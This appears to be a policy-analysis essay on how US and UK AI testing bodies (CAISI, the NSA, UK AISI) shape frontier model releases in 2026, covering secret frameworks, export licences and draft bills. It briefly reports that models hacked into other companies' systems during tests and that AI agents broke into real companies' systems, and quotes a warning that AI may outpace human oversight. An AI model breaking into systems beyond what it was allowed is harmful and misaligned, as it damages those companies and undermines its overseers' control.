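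The Federation of American Scientists complained in October that there were still no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and suggested that NIST publish some. Without them, a bank that officials leave off the list cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

It is unclear whether CAISI has any part in choosing partners. Its tests can show how dangerous a model might be, but not whether a particular company would keep the model secure.

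In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which fits the reports about Gold Eagle. But the company had described similar arrangements for Mythos 5 in June, before anyone reported on the programme.

### The framework finished in August

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta were still waiting to see the details on the day officials were due to present them. The three that commented may have seen only an early draft.

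The presentation took place at the White House on 4 August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the companies there included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and they accepted the arrangement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft.

The companies would have found it hard to refuse that week, because Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies' systems during tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Altman had also visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's coming models.

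Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the two sides follow agreed rules on security, confidentiality and the company's intellectual property while officials test it. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other developers therefore had to decide whether to join before they could read the rules. Nolan reported that the smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

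Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way, many of which CAISI had been doing. Transformer had reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the new standards. The framework is still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether CAISI was given that role.

### How the NSA gained influence

The ONCD did not win control of the testing either. Axios reported that by mid-June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had responded too slowly. Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave. Congress had created the ONCD in 2021 to coordinate work on new cyber problems, but Lawfare doubted that the office had ever led the government's response to Mythos.

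The NSA had the formal authority to decide which models were covered, and it wanted access to all AI models. On 27 August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not say which companies were taking part. *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026) says the agency was already discussing tests with developers.

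The order provides for government access only to covered models. But the NSA can't tell whether a model is good enough at hacking to be covered until someone has tested it, so it also needs access to some models that turn out to fall below the threshold.

The NSA may also want the models for its own use. Bennet reports that Kosiba linked the approach to a White House directive on adopting AI. This was probably the memorandum Trump signed on 5 June, which told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore be testing models it also wants to use, which would give it a reason to favour early access for itself and slower release to everyone else.

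*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by December the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowing them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, so they could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If he means other models, the government has stopped releases the public never heard about.

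According to the same report, the government intervened in research before there was a product to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did so.

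In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on "super intelligence". VandeHei thinks the NSA's work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency. Cairncross had wanted a testing centre in the director's office that spring, so influence over AI has moved towards the office he proposed, but not to him. It is unclear whether CAISI has a role in the task force.

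### Whether the White House approves releases

The White House denies that it approves models. A White House official told Axios in July that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's language against compulsory licensing and said that any tests or meetings were voluntary.

The denial is mostly right about American law in general, because no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But it does not fit what happened to Anthropic, which for 18 days needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5. In practice, this stopped the company from selling the model to anyone. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required".

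For OpenAI, the best evidence against the official account is Altman's memo, in which a named executive told his own staff that the government was approving customers one by one. The public knows the memo only through press reports. The source who described a "green light", CNBC's two sources on Gold Eagle and VandeHei's account of rejected models also count against the official account, but they are weaker evidence. Most of the people behind these claims are unnamed, and some may have wanted to blame the government for a delay or exaggerate their own importance.

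The government probably approves some of the most powerful models informally. A company can legally say no, but it risks an export ban or other retaliation. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what will happen if the 30 days end while officials and a developer still disagree about a flaw. The voluntary framework seems to let the developer go ahead, but the export controls showed how quickly the government could stop it.

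### How much CAISI influences the decisions

Transformer says CAISI's position is weak because neither the companies nor other officials have any legal duty to listen to it. The known cases mostly support this. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of abilities they already knew about. There is no public evidence that a CAISI finding caused either restriction.

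CAISI may have had more influence on lifting restrictions. Officials heard, or at least could have heard, its view of Anthropic's filters before the ban ended, and OpenAI's public launch followed CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6. A good result from CAISI may help a company get its model released. But CAISI would be a gatekeeper only if its bad results could also stop a launch, and no publicly known case shows that. National Review warned in 2024 that the institute was becoming a regulator, but other officials gained control instead.

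The best argument that CAISI still matters is that the people with authority need someone who understands the models. CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury knows about banks but has little experience of AI, according to the Brennan Center. VandeHei believes only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the top models for cyber risks, though CAISI's technical staff are also highly regarded. The NSA has far more people and knows more about codebreaking, but CAISI has spent longer learning how to test AI models, and developers still go to it, as they did with their worries about encryption.

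But officials can use that expertise without giving CAISI any authority. If the White House carries out its October plan to take three of CAISI's senior officials, those officials might have more influence on releases than they had at CAISI, but CAISI would have fewer experienced people to run its tests.

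## Attempts to give the institutes legal powers

None of the main laws proposed in 2026 would turn CAISI or UK AISI into a full gatekeeper. Two American bills would give CAISI more money and a more secure place in government, and a British clause would give ministers new powers over AI developers. A draft written by Anthropic would let the American government block a release, but only in extreme cases.

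### What a law would have to supply

To let CAISI hold back a dangerous model, Congress would have to require developers to submit new models before release. A developer could comply by submitting the finished product with every safeguard switched on, so the testers would also need a right to information, including the company's own test results and a version without safeguards.

Someone would need the power to delay or block the release. This could be the testers, a minister or a judge, provided that the law treated a bad test result as a reason to act.

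Secure funding matters more once testing is compulsory, because an understaffed institute can no longer just test fewer models. Either every developer has to wait, or the testers approve models they have barely examined.

The head of the institute would also need protection from dismissal. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days. A director who can lose the job that easily will find it hard to block a launch the president wants or to approve a model from a company the president dislikes.

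### The American bills

The most ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft by US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Transformer reports that it would authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its current appropriation and slightly more than UK AISI's budget. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate vote.

The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee independent auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. CAISI would supervise the auditors but would not decide what happens to the models. Governments regulate financial audits in a similar way, and an unfavorable audit can do a company a lot of damage because investors read it. An AI audit would have that effect only if customers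 or the public could see the results.

Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes what is probably the same draft. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. Most Democrats thought the ban was too broad, which almost ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. The ban could also weaken outside testing, because California's law is one of the reasons developers pay for it.

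Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing duties into law. Some members wanted to add funding closer to the $100 million, but a House rule stops the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it does already, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

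Establishing CAISI in law would still be useful. A commerce secretary could no longer close it or rewrite its duties without Congress, and researchers might be more willing to join. But a law probably would not have saved Burns's job or stopped White House officials from telling CAISI to pause its reports.

The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Some members have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move to a security department might make CAISI publish even less.

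### Anthropic's draft

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge.

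The word "imminent" could make the power very hard to use, because CAISI's tests show what a model can do but not whether anyone is about to use it to cause harm. Even if a model gave excellent help with a biological weapon, the government could lose in court because it could not name anyone who was building one. Amazon's discovery that Fable 5 would write code to exploit a software flaw would almost certainly not have met this requirement.

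The draft would therefore have protected Anthropic better than the law did in June, when Howard Lutnick took its models offline with a private letter, but only if the final bill also limited export controls. Otherwise, officials could avoid the judge by sending another letter.

Neely, a consultant on AI governance, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, which is more useful than voluntary principles. But he warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet, and that the bill's effect would depend on details such as the burden of proof. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, although it also proposed a power over itself that the two congressional bills lack.

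### The American bills after the November elections

None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new majority should make it easier for Congress to pass a stronger bill and harder to pass a broad ban on state laws. But Trump can veto a stronger bill. Butcher reports that Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves, and that he recently presided over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies.

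Bullock expected Congress to take a sudden interest in CAISI after something frightening happened. AI agents broke into real companies' systems that same summer, and Congress had not acted by December. The elections took up much of the time in between, so 2027 will be a better test of his forecast.

### Britain's promise to legislate

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but two years later ministers had not kept the promise. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such a law used to depend on guesses about future AI, but that Anthropic's Mythos has made the danger real.

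Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In early September his ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Later that month more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

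The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Burnham in the House of Commons about Anthropic's decision not to send Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then told an audience at Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He reasoned that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country, which also lacks the energy and data centres to build one. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without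 a licence, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument also doesn't help UK AISI, because the models it most needs to test come from American companies that train them in the United States.

### Powers in the cyber bill

Within weeks, ministers tried another route. On 19 October the government proposed adding a measure on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest change that would help the government understand how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry.

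Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what seems to be the same clause as far more powerful. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposed the clause and complained that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it, so the article may describe the widest possible use of the powers. The two accounts are compatible, since governments often ask for broad powers for modest purposes.

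It is unclear whether the clause remained in the bill. The bill had still not passed on 30 November, when the government promised to pass it. The government's summary of the bill that day covered data centres, fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but did not mention inspecting AI developers.

Other members of Parliament also tried to add powers. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed emergency powers for cases where a minister reasonably believes that AI running in a data centre has helped to compromise an important computer network. These powers would help after something had gone wrong, but they would not let anyone examine a model before release. Two members of the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed an amendment only to find out whether one of the bill's main definitions included generative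 AI (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

| Proposal | Duty to submit models | Right to information | Power to delay or block | Secure funding | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, but developers need a licensed auditor | Probably, on catastrophic risks | No | $100 million, if Congress provides it | CAISI's role would be in law, but its director is probably unprotected |
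| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | No | No | Up to $20 million | Same |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if a judge finds an imminent catastrophic threat | Unclear | Unclear |
| British government's clause | Possibly, when ministers order a test | Yes, through inspections | Unclear, but ministers could penalise refusal | No | No |
| Sobel's amendment | No | No | Only in an emergency | No | No |

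The British clause, as written, comes closest to making a government tester powerful, but it would give the powers to the government, and it is unclear how far UK AISI would use them. The institute would still exist only as long as ministers wanted it to.

### How UK AISI influences policy without powers

UK AISI already affects what the British government does, mostly through its people. Jade Leung, one of the institute's leaders, advised Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, and in September 2026 became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce as well as the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Transformer judged in July that the institute had more influence across government than CAISI, partly because it works with other bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

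UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable than earlier models, and in April ministers used the finding in an open letter warning business leaders about cyberattacks. At the same time, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, published a letter in the Financial Times urging organisations to improve their security (wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026)). Although the institute could not make Anthropic change anything, it could help those who would have to defend themselves against such models.

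Influence of this kind depends on who is in office and whether they want to listen. Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that it had asked in July for a meeting and had no definite answer almost two months later. A law requiring the institute to report to Parliament would make it less dependent on the prime minister of the day.

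### The letter of 29 November

The institute's influence was most visible at the end of November. On the 29th its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks, and he had them publish it the next day.

They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They said this had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that current safety methods have serious limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows these methods will work on much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter at some length.

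The institute's own tests supported part of this. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. These figures are good evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon improve itself without people.

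Burnham presented the letter's conclusion to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles for the compact: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

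The letter was one of several causes. Burnham had promised in the autumn to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. In the week before the letter, the work and pensions department had to take services offline after an attack that Burnham believed AI had assisted. Even so, few research bodies can get a prime minister to repeat their conclusions to Parliament within a day.

Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to be transparent, and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI. He did not announce any new right to test models, and the companies can decline the offer, so his principle of independent checks is hard to guarantee.

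### Whether compulsion would cost the institutes cooperation

The European Union has a law of the kind that Britain and the United States lack. Under its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information about general-purpose models and access to test them. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little experience of them yet. Even the EU does not require developers to get approval before each release.

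People who prefer voluntary testing fear that compulsion would damage the institutes' good relationship with companies. A company required to submit its models might let its lawyers decide what to send, and stop sharing early copies or versions without safeguards. British ministers can also point to the access that voluntary testing has secured. In June, one told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

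Developers could also respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. Britain has no major developer of general-purpose models, so it depends on foreign ones. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law requiring developers to submit models, so the 7% must have had other causes, perhaps including privacy rules. The difference of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better, though still rough, guide to the share of releases that stricter AI rules might delay or prevent.

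Supporters of compulsory access can reply that voluntary access failed in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, apparently at the White House's request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access and that only legislation would give it a legal right to access models. However, they mainly recommend that it depend less on early access, for example by supporting private British testing companies and doing more research on how to verify AI systems.

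The reply is weaker than it seems, because a British law would probably apply only to models on sale in Britain, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Such a law might have worked better for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models launched in late September, because their developers wanted British customers and would have had to either delay the British launch or ask the White House for permission to share the models sooner.

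Parliament could require developers to give the institute the finished model a few weeks before its British launch. Sharing early copies and working together on repairs could stay voluntary, since they benefit developers too.

The fear of losing cooperation is less convincing in the United States, because the leading developers are based there and cannot easily avoid American law. The government also compelled Anthropic in June without a testing law. A law with known tests, a fixed deadline and a right to go to court would restrict the companies, but also the officials who can now stop a release with a letter.
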